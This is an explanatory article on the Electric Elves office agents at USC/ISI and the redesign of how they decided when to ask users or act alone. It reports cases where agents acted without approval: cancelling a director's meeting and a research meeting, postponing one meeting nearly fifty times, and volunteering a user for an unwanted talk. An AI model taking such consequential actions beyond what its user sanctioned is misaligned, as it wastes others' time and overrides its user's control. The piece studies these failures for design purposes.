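# The Electric Elves Office Assistants at USC/ISI: Their Autonomy Errors and the Redesign That Followed

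## The research group, its agents and what they did

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that began working in June 2000 for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in Marina del Rey. A software agent is a program that monitors some part of the world and acts on somebody's behalf. Most of the Electric Elves agents served one person each. They checked whether their users would make it to meetings and rescheduled the meetings if not, put users forward as speakers, and ordered lunch. In each of these jobs, the agent had to decide when to ask its user and when to act alone. The first version got this wrong often enough, for instance by cancelling meetings that should have gone ahead, that the group rebuilt the part of the software that made the decision.

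### Who built it, who used it, and when

The project's home page, Information Sciences Institute's *Electric Elves*, lists three teams from ISI's Intelligent Systems Division, which combined their existing work. Milind Tambe and David Pynadath brought Teamcore, which gets separately written programs to act as a team. Craig Knoblock, Kristina Lerman and Jean Oh brought Ariadne, which extracts data from websites. Yolanda Gil, Hans Chalupsky and Tom Russ brought matchmakers, programs that identify who can do a given job or which people share research interests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, supported the project through a programme, managed by Jim Hendler, on the control of agent-based systems. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research also gave a grant.

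The group wanted its agents eventually to do more than reschedule meetings. *Electric Elves*, a short paper of November 2000 by Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (the group used the same main title for several publications), describes future military and disaster-response organisations in which everyone has an agent. In a crisis, those agents could volunteer their users for a deployment and check that the resulting team had the skills and equipment it needed. The researchers used their own division at ISI as the testbed, applying the work, in their words, to "our own daily lives".

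The researchers who built the agents also used them. They began with a two-week trial for five people, who had five workstations, two handheld computers and one GPS receiver between them, and then extended the system to about ten members of the research group. Tambe and Pynadath each had an agent, as did several of their colleagues and a project assistant. Short-term visitors sometimes got a temporary one.

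The agents' users were ten researchers in the group itself, which affects how far to trust the reports of use. When an agent cancelled the wrong meeting, the people who lost the meeting could read the code and had reason to find out why. But because they understood the system and their publications depended on it, they probably put up with more from it than an ordinary office would. The same group also wrote the accounts of how well the system worked.

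Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) report in *Electric Elves*, a magazine article about the whole system, that the agents started on 1 June 2000 and ran day and night, apart from interruptions for bug fixes and improvements. They count about 15 agents: nine for individual people, two matchmakers, a flight tracker, a scheduler and a few others. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article first published in 2002, report ten users and say that between five and ten personal agents were usually running. The number varied over the period, which probably explains the difference.

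It is much less clear when the agents stopped running. Scerri and colleagues describe heavy use from June to December 2000. After that, people moved away and students graduated, which greatly reduced the user base, though a smaller number of people still had the system running when the article went to press. Neither that article nor the project's home page gives a closing date, and the home page still describes the agents as in operation "since June 1, 2000". *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective by some of the same researchers, mentions only seven months of continual activity, which matches June to December 2000, the period for which the group published figures. The group also built other applications under the Elves name. *Beyond the Elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) mentions one for scheduling visitors and one for monitoring travel, which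 later went to DARPA.

### A late arrival

Suppose a researcher has a meeting at three o'clock and at ten to three is still sitting in traffic. The researcher's personal agent is called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. (Every user's agent had the same name, so the publications speak of "Tambe's Friday" or "Pynadath's Friday".)

Friday has read about the meeting in the electronic calendar and now has to estimate where its user is. Outdoors, the user may carry a Palm VII, a wireless handheld organiser, fitted with a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver. Inside the building, infrared communications give the user's location, and activity on the user's computer suggests that somebody is at the desk. In this case the GPS reading puts the researcher several miles away, too far to arrive by three.

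None of these sources shows what the user intends to do, so Friday mostly has to guess. A user still typing at 2:59 may be about to leave for the meeting, may have forgotten it, or may have decided to skip it.

Friday therefore sends the user a message asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it, or let it proceed without them. The message appears as a dialog box if the user is at a workstation, and otherwise goes to their Palm VII or a mobile phone with basic web access. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a dialog box and an hour for a Palm, which is too long to wait when a meeting is due to start in ten minutes.

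If the researcher answers, Friday passes the decision to the Fridays of everyone else in the meeting, and each of those tells its own user. If no answer comes, Friday must decide by itself whether to announce that its user will or will not attend, postpone the meeting by a shorter or longer time, or cancel it. It then informs the others in the same way. Pynadath and colleagues report that when users were stuck on the drive to ISI and could not respond, their Fridays correctly postponed the meetings. Users could also request a delay themselves, for example of 15 minutes, through the dialog box, and did not have to write to all the other participants.

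### Why one silent agent held up the whole group

The Electric Elves agents treated a meeting as a joint commitment, so an unanswered reminder affected other people too, whereas an unanswered reminder from an ordinary calendar harms only the person who ignored it.

The Teamcore software gave every agent, Fridays and matchmakers alike, a go-between program that recorded which teams the agent belonged to and what it had undertaken to do for them. These programs followed STEAM, a general model of teamwork that Tambe had published in 1997. The model covers how team members take on a shared goal and drop it together, what they need to tell each other while pursuing it, and how the team reorganises if a member fails. STEAM supplied coordination rules for any joint activity, so programmers did not have to write separate ones for meetings, visits and lunches. The 2000 paper uses "Friday" for the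 part that handles the user's preferences, as distinct from the Teamcore program that handles the team's plans. Scerri and colleagues mostly use "Friday" for the whole personal agent.

Each Friday's role in a meeting was to ensure that its user arrived at the scheduled time. The roles were linked by a single constraint, that everyone should be there at the same time. A Friday that expected its user to be late could satisfy the constraint by getting the meeting moved, or warn the others that its user was not coming. If it did neither, the other agents had no reason to change the plan, and their users went to the meeting room and waited. In a meeting of six, if one agent sent no word for ten minutes, the other five people would lose fifty minutes in total.

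Postponing a meeting also disrupted everyone's schedule. Friday could therefore do harm both by waiting for an answer and by acting without one, mostly to people other than its user.

### Speakers, lunches and whereabouts

The research group held regular meetings at which someone had to present. Previously, one member had emailed the group to find a volunteer. The agents replaced this with an auction, which fitted their teamwork model, STEAM, well because it requires a team to fill any role that becomes vacant.

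Each user's Friday agent could bid on the user's behalf to give the talk, and a separate agent acted as auctioneer. A bid had two digits, each one or zero, showing whether the user was capable of giving the talk and whether the user was willing, so 1,1 meant both. Phosphorus, one of the matchmakers, supplied the capability value. Willingness was harder to determine because it depended on what the user wanted that week. In one auction that Scerri and colleagues illustrate, the Friday of group member Jay Modi bid that he was capable but unwilling, and Paul Scerri, whose agent had made the highest bid, eventually got the talk. Users could follow the bidding on screen and intervene.

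The agents also ordered food for lunch meetings and for people working late. They picked from a set of nearby restaurants, chose meals that other people had rated highly, and faxed the order to the restaurant with delivery instructions. The group used this often. Chalupsky and colleagues recall the owner of a local Subway saying that he might have to think about marketing to computers, since more and more of them were ordering food.

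The Fridays were already tracking their users, so the group also put their locations on a web page called the People Locator. It showed where each member was, next to a telephone number and an email link. If the page showed Pynadath in his office, Tambe could ring him; if he was out, an email would still reach his handheld. Only members of the group knew the page's address, and there was little other privacy protection at that stage.

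### Adjustable autonomy

Friday's problem belongs to a research field called adjustable autonomy. An agent has adjustable autonomy if it can change, from case to case, how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to others. A fixed setting would not have suited an office. Friday would have annoyed its user and saved hardly any time if it had asked about everything, but without ever asking it would sooner or later have made a serious mistake. Chalupsky and colleagues give the examples of ordering an expensive dinner for a user who isn't hungry and committing a user to a talk they have no time to prepare.

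The basic step is a transfer of control, which means giving someone else the right to make a particular decision, or taking that right back. When Friday asks its user whether to delay the three o'clock meeting, it transfers control of only that decision. Friday has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be, and if it asked by email, it may be unable to detect whether the user has read the question.

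Scerri and colleagues list several tests that earlier systems used to decide when to make such a transfer. The agent hands the decision over if the expected benefit of asking is greater than that of acting alone, if it is very uncertain, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if it lacks the ability to decide. These tests are sensible for one agent and one user, since they weigh the quality of the decision against the bother of an interruption. But they don't account for everybody else who is waiting for the outcome, or for the possibility that the user never replies. In a team, the agent also has to keep the group coordinated, and this third aim can conflict with the other two.

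Scerri and colleagues describe a case by specifying six things: the agent, the joint activity, the agent's role in it, the constraints that link that role to other people's, the decision to make, and the people or programs able to make it. In the late-arrival case, the agent is Friday, the activity is the meeting, and Friday's role is to get the user there on time. The constraint is that everyone must attend together, the decision is whether the user will attend as scheduled, and either the user or Friday could make it. The agent must then choose the actions with the best expected result for the team as a whole, which is a more demanding standard than doing what its own user would prefer.

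Four decisions in Electric Elves required this kind of reasoning. The most frequent was whether a user would attend a meeting on time, which the researchers also considered the most difficult.

Another decision was when to close a speaker auction. Bids could arrive over several days and some never came, so the auctioneer had to weigh the chance of a better candidate against the time the speaker needed to prepare. The alternative decision-maker was the team's human leader, who was worth involving because the group could end up with the same speaker week after week even if every agent bid properly.

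Friday also had to decide whether its user was willing to take on an open role, such as giving the talk. Scerri and colleagues treat this decision as similar to the attendance and auction decisions and say little more about how it worked. An early version of Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

The remaining decision was whether to order lunch and what to order. It used simpler logic than the other three, and Scerri and colleagues do not regard it as a real test of the problem. Chalupsky and colleagues list meal ordering among the decisions that the system made "without any autonomy", by which they mean that Friday asked its user what to do. They planned to use the same method for it later as for the other decisions.

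## The first design: learned rules and a five-minute time-out

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers when to ask and when to act alone. The group did not want to tune each agent by hand, and a program called CAP (Calendar Apprentice) had already learned a similar job. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes how a secretary had used CAP since June 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar, while the program kept learning from the secretary's choices.

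CAP advised its user on how to schedule meetings, and the user could ignore poor advice. Friday used the same learning method, but it could send its decisions to everyone else in a meeting without anyone checking them first.

### One tree for what to do, another for whether to ask

During training, Friday recorded the circumstances of each decision and asked its user what to do. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions on its own in future.

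Scerri and colleagues count a dozen recorded attributes, while Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues count eleven in their 2000 conference paper, *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*. Some were the usual details of a calendar entry, such as the place, the time and any equipment reserved. Others described the rest of the team, including how many people would attend and how senior the most important of them was. Friday took this information from sources such as calendar files and organisation charts.

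The group deliberately included the other people. Suppose the leader of a discussion is missing and Friday could offer its user as a replacement. Even if the user is proficient in the topic, they may want Friday to ask before committing them, depending on who else will be there. Tambe and colleagues considered this the main difference between their approach and earlier work, which had adapted an agent's autonomy only to the individual user.

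Friday then passed the recorded cases to C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. C4.5 finds the attribute that best separates cases with different answers and splits the cases on it. It repeats this within each group until most cases in the group have the same answer or no further split helps. This produces a set of branching rules. To decide a new case, the agent follows the branches that match it and takes the answer at the end.

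Friday learned two trees in this way. The action tree gave the user's preferred action, such as delaying the meeting, and the permission tree indicated whether the user wanted to be asked first. If the permission tree indicated that Friday should act alone, Friday carried out that action. Otherwise it asked the user.

### How a tree over-generalises

A tree can fit all its training examples and still be wrong about the next case. In an invented example with only two attributes, a user has been late for six meetings, and each time Friday has asked what to do.

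| Meeting | Time of day | People attending | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning | 2 | Cancel |
| 2 | Morning | 2 | Cancel |
| 3 | Morning | 2 | Cancel |
| 4 | Afternoon | 2 | Delay |
| 5 | Afternoon | 6 | Delay |
| 6 | Afternoon | 7 | Delay |

The user cancelled the three morning meetings because they were informal chats with a student in the next office and could be held at any time, but neither attribute records that reason.

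C4.5 scores each possible split by how much uncertainty it removes, measured in bits, divided by the information in the split itself. With three answers of each kind, the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. Splitting by time of day removes all of it, for a score of 1. Splitting the two-person meetings from the larger ones leaves a group with three cancellations and one delay, so it removes only about 0.46 bits and scores 0.5. C4.5 therefore splits by time of day, and the resulting tree, which cancels in the morning and delays in the afternoon, is right for all six examples.

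The user is then late for a morning meeting with eight people, one of whom has flown in for it, and the action tree gives "cancel". The split was still perfect because the user had not yet chosen to delay a large morning meeting.

If the permission tree has Friday ask first, the user can still correct the mistake. But that tree was learned from the same six meetings. If, after each chat with the student, the user told Friday that it could handle such cases alone, the permission tree may also have split on the time of day. In that case, Friday will cancel the eight-person meeting without asking the user.

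### Early tests

The group first tried the method on 58 real meetings from its members' scheduling programs. Tambe and colleagues made five data sets, each with 36 randomly chosen meetings for training and the other 22 for testing. They measured how often the learned rules correctly predicted the autonomy the user would want the agent to have. Accuracy rose with the number of training examples, usually reaching 91% (20 of 22 predictions correct).

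Scerri and colleagues later called these tests promising, and the figure is good for so few examples. However, Tambe and colleagues don't report the score for always guessing the most common answer, so it is hard to tell how much the trees had learned. The score also counts all mistakes equally, so two wrong predictions in 22 could mean two unnecessary questions, or two occasions on which the agent acted alone when the user would have stopped it.

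Using more than 36 examples did not raise accuracy further. The difficult cases were meetings of medium importance, where users' answers sometimes looked inconsistent. Tambe and colleagues suggest that the users may really have been inconsistent, or that the eleven attributes may have left out something that mattered to them.

The tests also did not cover users who failed to reply. Friday learned its user's preferences by asking, so every training example included an answer.

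### Waiting without limit

The first failure in use occurred when a user didn't reply to Friday. If the permission tree required Friday to ask the user, Friday sent its question and waited indefinitely for an answer. Meanwhile, the other participants sat in the meeting room, expecting word from the absent person's Friday. None came, and they wasted their time.

Chalupsky and colleagues trace the problem to the users, who refused to let Friday make certain decisions alone but were sometimes unavailable when those decisions came up. People reasonably want a say in the meetings they care about, but someone who is late for a meeting is often in a car or in another meeting, and so is less likely than usual to answer Friday's question.

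The permission tree could not correct for this. Its output was based on what the user had wanted in similar cases, and none of the attributes that Tambe and colleagues name measures how long a question has gone unanswered. If the tree's output was to ask the user at 2:50, it would be the same at 3:10, even if the user had not replied.

### Five minutes, then act

To fix this, the group added a fixed five-minute limit. If the user did not reply in that time, Friday stopped waiting and carried out the action its learned tree gave.

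According to Scerri and colleagues, performance improved because the limit capped how long other people could wait. If Friday asks its question just as the meeting is due to start, the others wait at most five minutes for a decision, and if it asks five minutes earlier, nobody has to wait.

But the time-out also cancelled the permission tree's protection. Friday asked in the cases where the user had not trusted it to decide. If the user did not answer within five minutes, it used the action tree to decide anyway, with no new information about the user's wishes. If the action tree had over-generalised, only the user's answer could have stopped the mistake.

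The five-minute time-out was also only as long as the average reply took at a workstation, and much shorter than the hour it took on a Palm. If reply times followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a reply in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited, then e^(−5/5), or 37%, of questions at a workstation and e^(−5/60), or 92%, on a Palm would still have been unanswered after five minutes. The real distribution may have been different, but Friday would usually have made the decision before a user who was away from their desk replied.

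The limit also stayed at five minutes whether Friday was about to postpone a meeting briefly, which is easy to put right, or cancel it, which may not be. When the group ran this version around the clock, Friday wrongly cancelled two meetings, postponed another almost fifty times and volunteered a user for a talk he did not want to give.

### What earlier researchers had proposed

Comparing expected benefits was the most fully worked out of the earlier tests for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. It came from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, whose program LookOut helped people make appointments from their email. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how LookOut chose between doing nothing, asking the user, and going ahead.

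When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Its initial training used about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. It then compared the expected utility of acting and of not acting, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the two quantities are:

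- acting: p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)
- not acting: p × (value of not acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of not acting when unwanted)

Suppose, with invented values, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, while leaving it closed is worth 0.4 if the user wants it and 1 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants it, opening the calendar has an expected value of p and leaving it closed has an expected value of 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.625, so the program should open the calendar only above that probability. LookOut could also ask the user when it was less confident, if the question seemed worth the interruption.

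LookOut had a time-out, so Scerri and colleagues are slightly unfair when they object that it does not deal with the possibility of getting no timely response. If the user ignored its question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared from the screen. The wait was longer if the user was more likely to want the service, and longer still if the program detected the user saying something like "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when somebody is too busy to reply.

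LookOut could withdraw without harm because it had one user at a workstation, who could still open the calendar by hand, and nobody else was waiting. If Friday had given up, a group of people would have been left sitting in a meeting room. The objection by Scerri and colleagues does hold for LookOut's calculation, which leaves out the chance that the user never answers and the harm to other people from waiting. In their own model, the best choice matches LookOut's as long as waiting does no harm, but can change once the harm grows quickly enough.

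The other rules were simpler. Gunderson and Martin (1999) had the agent hand over control whenever its uncertainty was high, Dorais and colleagues (1998) when a mistake could cause significant harm, and Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) when the agent lacked the ability to decide.

If Friday's user is late and has not said why, all three rules can call for Friday to ask the user what to do. Friday is uncertain what the user intends, a wrong cancellation could do real harm, and Friday cannot find out the user's wishes by itself. As Scerri and colleagues describe them, none of the rules covers what Friday should do next if the user does not reply.

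According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier work commonly assumed that users would answer promptly. That was reasonable for one person working at a screen with an assistant program, but users at ISI walked away from their screens.

### Would more examples have helped?

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced the costs, dealt with uncertainty and covered the special cases, but say it would have needed a very large amount of training data.

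Even if each of the eleven attributes had only two possible values, there would be 2,048 combinations, and the group had tested the method on 58 meetings. A tree does not need an example of every combination, but it does need examples of the rare meetings where a mistake would be serious. Friday also had to interrupt its user with a question to get each example, and the agent was meant partly to spare people such interruptions.

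More examples of the same kind might still have left a gap. The levelling-off at 36 examples is weak evidence of this, because the group had only 58 meetings and could not test much larger training sets. A better reason to think so is that the training answers recorded one user's preferences, but not how the decision burdened the other participants or what happened when nobody replied. The group eventually replaced the trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the designers could specify penalties and probabilities for such outcomes directly.

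In the model that Scerri and colleagues later developed, the best way to share decisions between agent and user depends on factors such as how quickly the user tends to reply and how fast the harm from waiting grows. A fixed rule can work well when these factors stay much the same from one decision to the next, and an agent could learn it from a modest number of examples. An assistant for someone who is always at the same desk would work in nearly such conditions. But Friday's users might answer within a minute or not at all, and the meeting they were late for might be a chat with one colleague or the weekly gathering of the whole group.

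## Two meetings cancelled by mistake

With the five-minute limit in place, the Friday assistants of two of the system's builders cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead. Tambe's cancelled a meeting with the division director, and Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

Scerri and colleagues describe each incident in one sentence. Tambe's Friday had over-generalised from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday reached its time-out, had to choose an action by itself, and chose the wrong one. The two errors would have looked the same to the other participants, but because their causes differed, fixing one would not have prevented the other.

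### A bad rule and an unanswered question

Tambe's Friday had applied a pattern from earlier meetings to a meeting that did not fit. It may well have had the information to distinguish this meeting from the others, because the recorded attributes included the seniority of the most important participant. But C4.5 uses an attribute only if it helps to separate the training examples, and few researchers meet their division director often enough to provide many examples of such meetings.

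Scerri and colleagues mention the time-out in their accounts of the cancelled research meeting and of the talk that Tambe did not want to give, but not in their account of the director's meeting. This suggests that Friday never asked Tambe about that meeting. If so, Friday's action tree wrongly gave "cancel" and its permission tree wrongly let it act alone. A longer time limit would then have made no difference.

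Pynadath's Friday must have asked him, because the time-out started only after Friday sent a question. The permission tree had therefore worked correctly. When Pynadath did not answer within five minutes, Friday took the action its other tree gave. That tree was wrong too, but a reply from Pynadath would have overruled it.

Scerri and colleagues draw a separate lesson from each case. To avoid cancelling the director's meeting, Friday needed to consider how harmful a wrong decision would be. To avoid cancelling the research meeting, it needed a less harmful action that would give its user more time to reply, such as postponing the meeting. The first version of Friday could postpone meetings, but it did so only when the action tree selected that option, never to wait for a reply.

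The group could not simply remove the time-out, because Friday would then have gone back to waiting indefinitely. In an earlier conference paper, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) concluded that an agent in a team has to be more careful about asking for help than one that serves a single user.

### A notation for what the agent might do

The group's solution was to have the agent plan a sequence of steps ahead of time, called a transfer-of-control strategy, and follow it until whoever has control makes the decision. H stands for asking the human user and A for letting the agent decide. A number in brackets gives the longest time the agent will wait, so H(5)A means that Friday asks the user, waits up to five minutes, and acts alone if no answer comes. When Scerri and colleagues leave out the number and write HA, they assume that the agent takes control back at the best possible moment.

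The original Friday acted alone (strategy A) if the permission tree allowed it and asked the user (strategy H) if the tree required it. The time-out replaced H with H(5)A, in which Friday asked first and then acted alone if the user didn't answer in time. Pynadath's Friday followed H(5)A when it cancelled the research meeting, and Tambe's Friday probably followed A.

Earlier researchers had mostly treated the problem as a single choice between H and A. A longer sequence lets the agent try a decision-maker who is very good but often unavailable, because the agent can take control back before the delay does serious harm. The sequence can also include other people. For example, if a colleague C could decide for the user, the agent might follow H(5)C(10)A. Another step, D, changes the team's arrangements, for instance by postponing a meeting.

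The number of possible strategies grows quickly. Three possible decision-makers and four steps give 3⁴, or 81, sequences, without counting D steps or different time limits, so the agent needs a way to compare them.

### What a strategy is worth

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies by their expected utility, just as LookOut compared acting with not acting. For strategies without D steps, the calculation needs three things.

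The first is decision quality (Q), the expected value of the decision that a particular person or agent would make. It accounts for both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do, so two agents that are wrong equally often can have very different decision quality if one is deciding about an informal chat and the other about a full lecture. Decision quality can also change over time. For example, a user usually knows better at 2:50 than at noon whether they will make a 3:00 meeting.

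The calculation also needs P(t), the probability density of a reply over time. The chance of a reply between the fifth and sixth minutes is the area under the curve between those two points. P(t) depends heavily on where the user is and how Friday contacts them.

The wait cost, W(t), is the total harm to the team from leaving the decision unmade until time t. For a meeting, this is mainly the time lost by the people waiting in the room. The wait cost never falls, and it stops growing at some deadline d, after which further delay does no more harm.

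A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far, Q(t) − W(t). The expected utilities (EU) of the three strategies follow from this.

- EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)
- EU(H) = ∫[0 to d] P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫[d to ∞] P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(d)) dt
- EU(HA) = ∫[0 to T] P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt + (Q_A(T) − W(T)) × ∫[T to ∞] P(t) dt

For A, the agent decides immediately, so the result is the quality of its decision minus any wait cost that has already built up.

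For H, the user might reply at any time. The formula takes each possible moment, multiplies the value of a reply at that moment by its probability, and adds up the results. The second integral covers replies after the deadline, when the wait cost no longer grows. (The published equation has W(D) in this term, apparently a misprint for the wait cost at the deadline.)

Under HA, the agent takes back control at time T. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive before T. The second part is the value of the agent's own decision at T, multiplied by the probability that the user has not replied by then.

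### The five-minute limit in numbers

These formulas show when a five-minute limit works well. Scerri and colleagues assume that reply times are exponentially distributed, so the earlier figures apply. When the limit runs out, 37% of questions at a workstation and 92% on a Palm are still unanswered.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 9, ignoring wait costs for now. At a workstation, H(5)A is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 9, or about 9.6. On a Palm, it is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 9, or about 9.1. The limit does little harm in either case because the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's.

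If the agent's decision is worth only 1, H(5)A falls to about 6.7 at a workstation and 1.7 on a Palm. A Palm user would then get almost the same result as if Friday had never asked.

Scerri and colleagues estimate that at ISI, Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's for some meetings, but for others, where a mistake would be more serious, the user's decisions were worth about ten times as much. They conclude that the model explains the failures they had seen, because H(5)A has a high expected utility when the decisions are similar in value and a very low one when the gap is tenfold.

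This explanation was made after the fact, and the tenfold gap is a rough estimate. But it also fits the earlier observation that performance improved when the group introduced the time-out. If most meetings were routine, a five-minute limit would have shortened the waiting at little risk, and would have caused problems only when the meeting was important and the user didn't respond.

### When the agent should take control back

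Scerri and colleagues next ask whether the agent should ever take control back from the user, or just keep waiting. They call their answer Lemma 1. An agent that has asked its user should eventually take control back if, at some time t before the deadline,

∫[t to d] P(t′) × W(t′) dt′ − W(t) > Q_H(t) − Q_A(t)

The left-hand side is the expected additional wait cost if the agent leaves the decision with the user. The right-hand side is how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's. The agent should take over once the expected wait cost exceeds the benefit of the user's better decision. This works only if P is the probability of a reply given that none has arrived by time t, although the published formula does not state this.

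The condition is easier to meet if the harm from waiting grows faster, if the user is less likely to reply, or if the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's.

Suppose that the team's wait cost is 0.2 per minute and that the user takes five minutes to reply on average, with the same chance of replying in each minute. The expected further cost of waiting is then 5 × 0.2, or 1. It is still 1 after half an hour of silence, because the chance of a reply in the next minute has not changed. If the user's decision is worth 9 more than the agent's, the agent should keep waiting. If it is worth only 0.5 more, the agent should not have asked. In neither case should the agent ask and then give up after five minutes. Scerri and colleagues point out that under such conditions the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely, even if the total wait cost could become high.

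A time limit makes sense if the situation gets worse as time passes. This can happen in two ways.

The cost of each further minute may rise. Scerri and colleagues assume this for meetings, using a wait cost that grows exponentially as people sit in the room. For an easier calculation, suppose the cost per minute grows more gently, starting at zero when Friday asks its question and rising by 0.1 every minute. Waiting then costs 0.5 per minute after five minutes and 1 after ten.

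Lemma 1 determines whether the agent should take control back at all. Differentiating the formula for HA gives the best moment to do so. If decision quality is constant, the agent should wait as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute, multiplied by the gain from having the user decide, is greater than the loss from waiting that minute. At a workstation, the chance of a reply is about 0.2 per minute. If the user's decision is worth 9 more than the agent's, the expected gain is 1.8 per minute, and the loss from waiting reaches that level after 18 minutes.

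The table gives the results for all four situations. The user's decision is always worth 10.

| How Friday asks | Value of the agent's decision | Value of H(5)A, including wait costs | Best time limit | Value with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 9 | 9.0 | 2 minutes | 9.2 |
| Palm | 9 | 7.9 | 10 seconds | 9.0 |
| Workstation | 1 | 6.0 | 18 minutes | 7.6 |
| Palm | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 |

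The best limit on how long the agent waits for the user's answer ranges from ten seconds to 18 minutes, so no single setting would have suited every meeting. When the agent's decision is almost as good as the user's, a five-minute wait does the team very little harm if the user is at a workstation. If the user is on a Palm, the same wait is worse than acting immediately, because it delays everyone for an answer that will probably not come.

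The last row is the most worrying because it describes an important meeting whose user is away from their desk. Even with the best limit, the strategy is worth only 1.1 out of a possible 10. The agent nearly always ends up guessing if the limit is short, and a long limit keeps everybody waiting. If Friday waited for a Palm reply without any limit, the average penalty for waiting would be about 95, even if the penalty stopped growing after an hour.

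The situation can also get worse if a reply becomes less likely. The calculations so far treat the user's typical reply speed as known. In practice, Friday often had uncertain information about where the user was, and silence is evidence that the user is away from their desk.

Suppose the user is equally likely to be at a workstation, where replies take five minutes on average, or away with a Palm, where they take an hour on average. When Friday sends its question, the expected wait is 32.5 minutes. After ten minutes without a reply, the probability that the user is at the workstation has fallen from 50% to about 14%, and the expected further wait has risen to about 52 minutes. If each minute of waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2, the expected loss from further waiting has risen from 6.5 to 10.5. If the user's decision is worth 9 more than the agent's, Friday was right to ask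 but should now stop waiting.

Scerri and colleagues conclude from their calculations that most strategies in Electric Elves should end with the agent making the decision, so they kept the idea of a time-out. The mistake was to use the same limit for every meeting and user, and to ignore how good the agent's decision would be when the time ran out.

### Putting a price on a wrong cancellation

A better time limit would not have helped if Tambe's Friday never asked him about the director's meeting. Decision quality is the part of the model that matters in that case, because it includes the harm a mistake would do.

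The group used C4.5 to find rules that gave the right answer as often as possible, so mistakenly cancelling a chat counted the same as mistakenly cancelling a meeting with a director. An agent that calculates expected utility weighs each error by how much harm it does.

Suppose Friday calculates a 90% chance that a meeting should be cancelled. A correct cancellation adds 10 points, and a wrong one subtracts 10 if the meeting is an informal chat or 100 if it is with the director. The user would always give the right answer immediately, but the interruption subtracts 3 points, so asking is worth 7 in both cases.

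- For the chat, cancelling without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so Friday should act alone.
- For the director's meeting, cancelling without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so Friday should ask first.

Friday's confidence is the same for both meetings, and only the harm from a mistake differs. With these values, Friday should cancel the chat without asking if its confidence is above 85%, but it should need more than 97% to cancel the director's meeting. The confidence Friday needs to act alone gets closer to 100% as the penalty for a mistake grows. This makes the agent ask about important meetings without a specific rule about directors.

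The method depends on a realistic estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If a user has cancelled three morning meetings out of three, a decision tree that simply counts its examples would give Friday 100% confidence that the next one should be cancelled too. The expected loss from a mistake is then zero, however large the penalty. Penalising errors protects against over-generalisation only if the model also allows for a chance of error that does not appear in the training examples.

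Pynadath's Friday had already asked him about the research meeting before cancelling it. Assigning values to the possible outcomes could still have helped when the five minutes ran out, because Friday would then have chosen the action with the highest expected value instead of the one its learned decision tree gave. Even a small chance that the group still wanted to meet could have been enough to rule out cancelling.

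With only H and A available, Friday could only keep ten people waiting or make a decision it was likely to get wrong. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would have inconvenienced everyone slightly, but it would have given Pynadath more time to reply.

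## A meeting delayed almost fifty times

In another failure of the first version, one user's Friday postponed the same meeting by five minutes almost fifty times, for a total delay of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but did not account for the nuisance to the other attendees.

Tambe's Friday had cancelled the director's meeting by applying a learned rule that was wrong for that case, but here the rule was reasonable each time Friday applied it. A five-minute delay is sensible when someone is going to be a few minutes late, and the user had presumably chosen it during training. When the user still wasn't there five minutes later, the same rule led Friday to delay the meeting by another five minutes.

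More training examples would probably not have fixed this. Friday asked its user about one late arrival at a time, and no user would have reached a forty-ninth delay and shown Friday what to do.

In a meeting of six, the other five people would each have received almost fifty new starting times, each at most a few minutes away. A single notice moving the meeting to the end of the afternoon would have left them free to work until then.

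### Why each delay looked cheap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that postponing a meeting carries a penalty of 1 point for the interruption, plus 0.1 points per minute for the disruption to the other participants' schedules. The penalty for a five-minute delay is then 1.5 points, compared with 10 for starting without the user.

An agent that looks only at its next step postpones the meeting because a delay loses 1.5 points and starting without the user loses 10. Five minutes later it makes the same comparison and postpones again. After seven delays the group has lost 10.5 points, more than it would have lost by starting without the user, and the agent keeps postponing. The first version of Friday didn't make this comparison because its decision trees contained no penalties, but adding a penalty for each delay would not have been enough to stop it.

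A fixed penalty per interruption is also too low. Scerri and colleagues point out that each delay annoys people more than the one before, so a third is much worse than a first. Suppose the interruption penalty is 1 point for the first delay, 2 for the second, and so on. The table gives the total penalty for postponing a meeting by an hour.

| Delays used | Total if every interruption costs 1 | Total if interruptions cost 1, 2, 3, … |
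|---|---|---|
| One of 60 minutes | 7 | 7 |
| Four of 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
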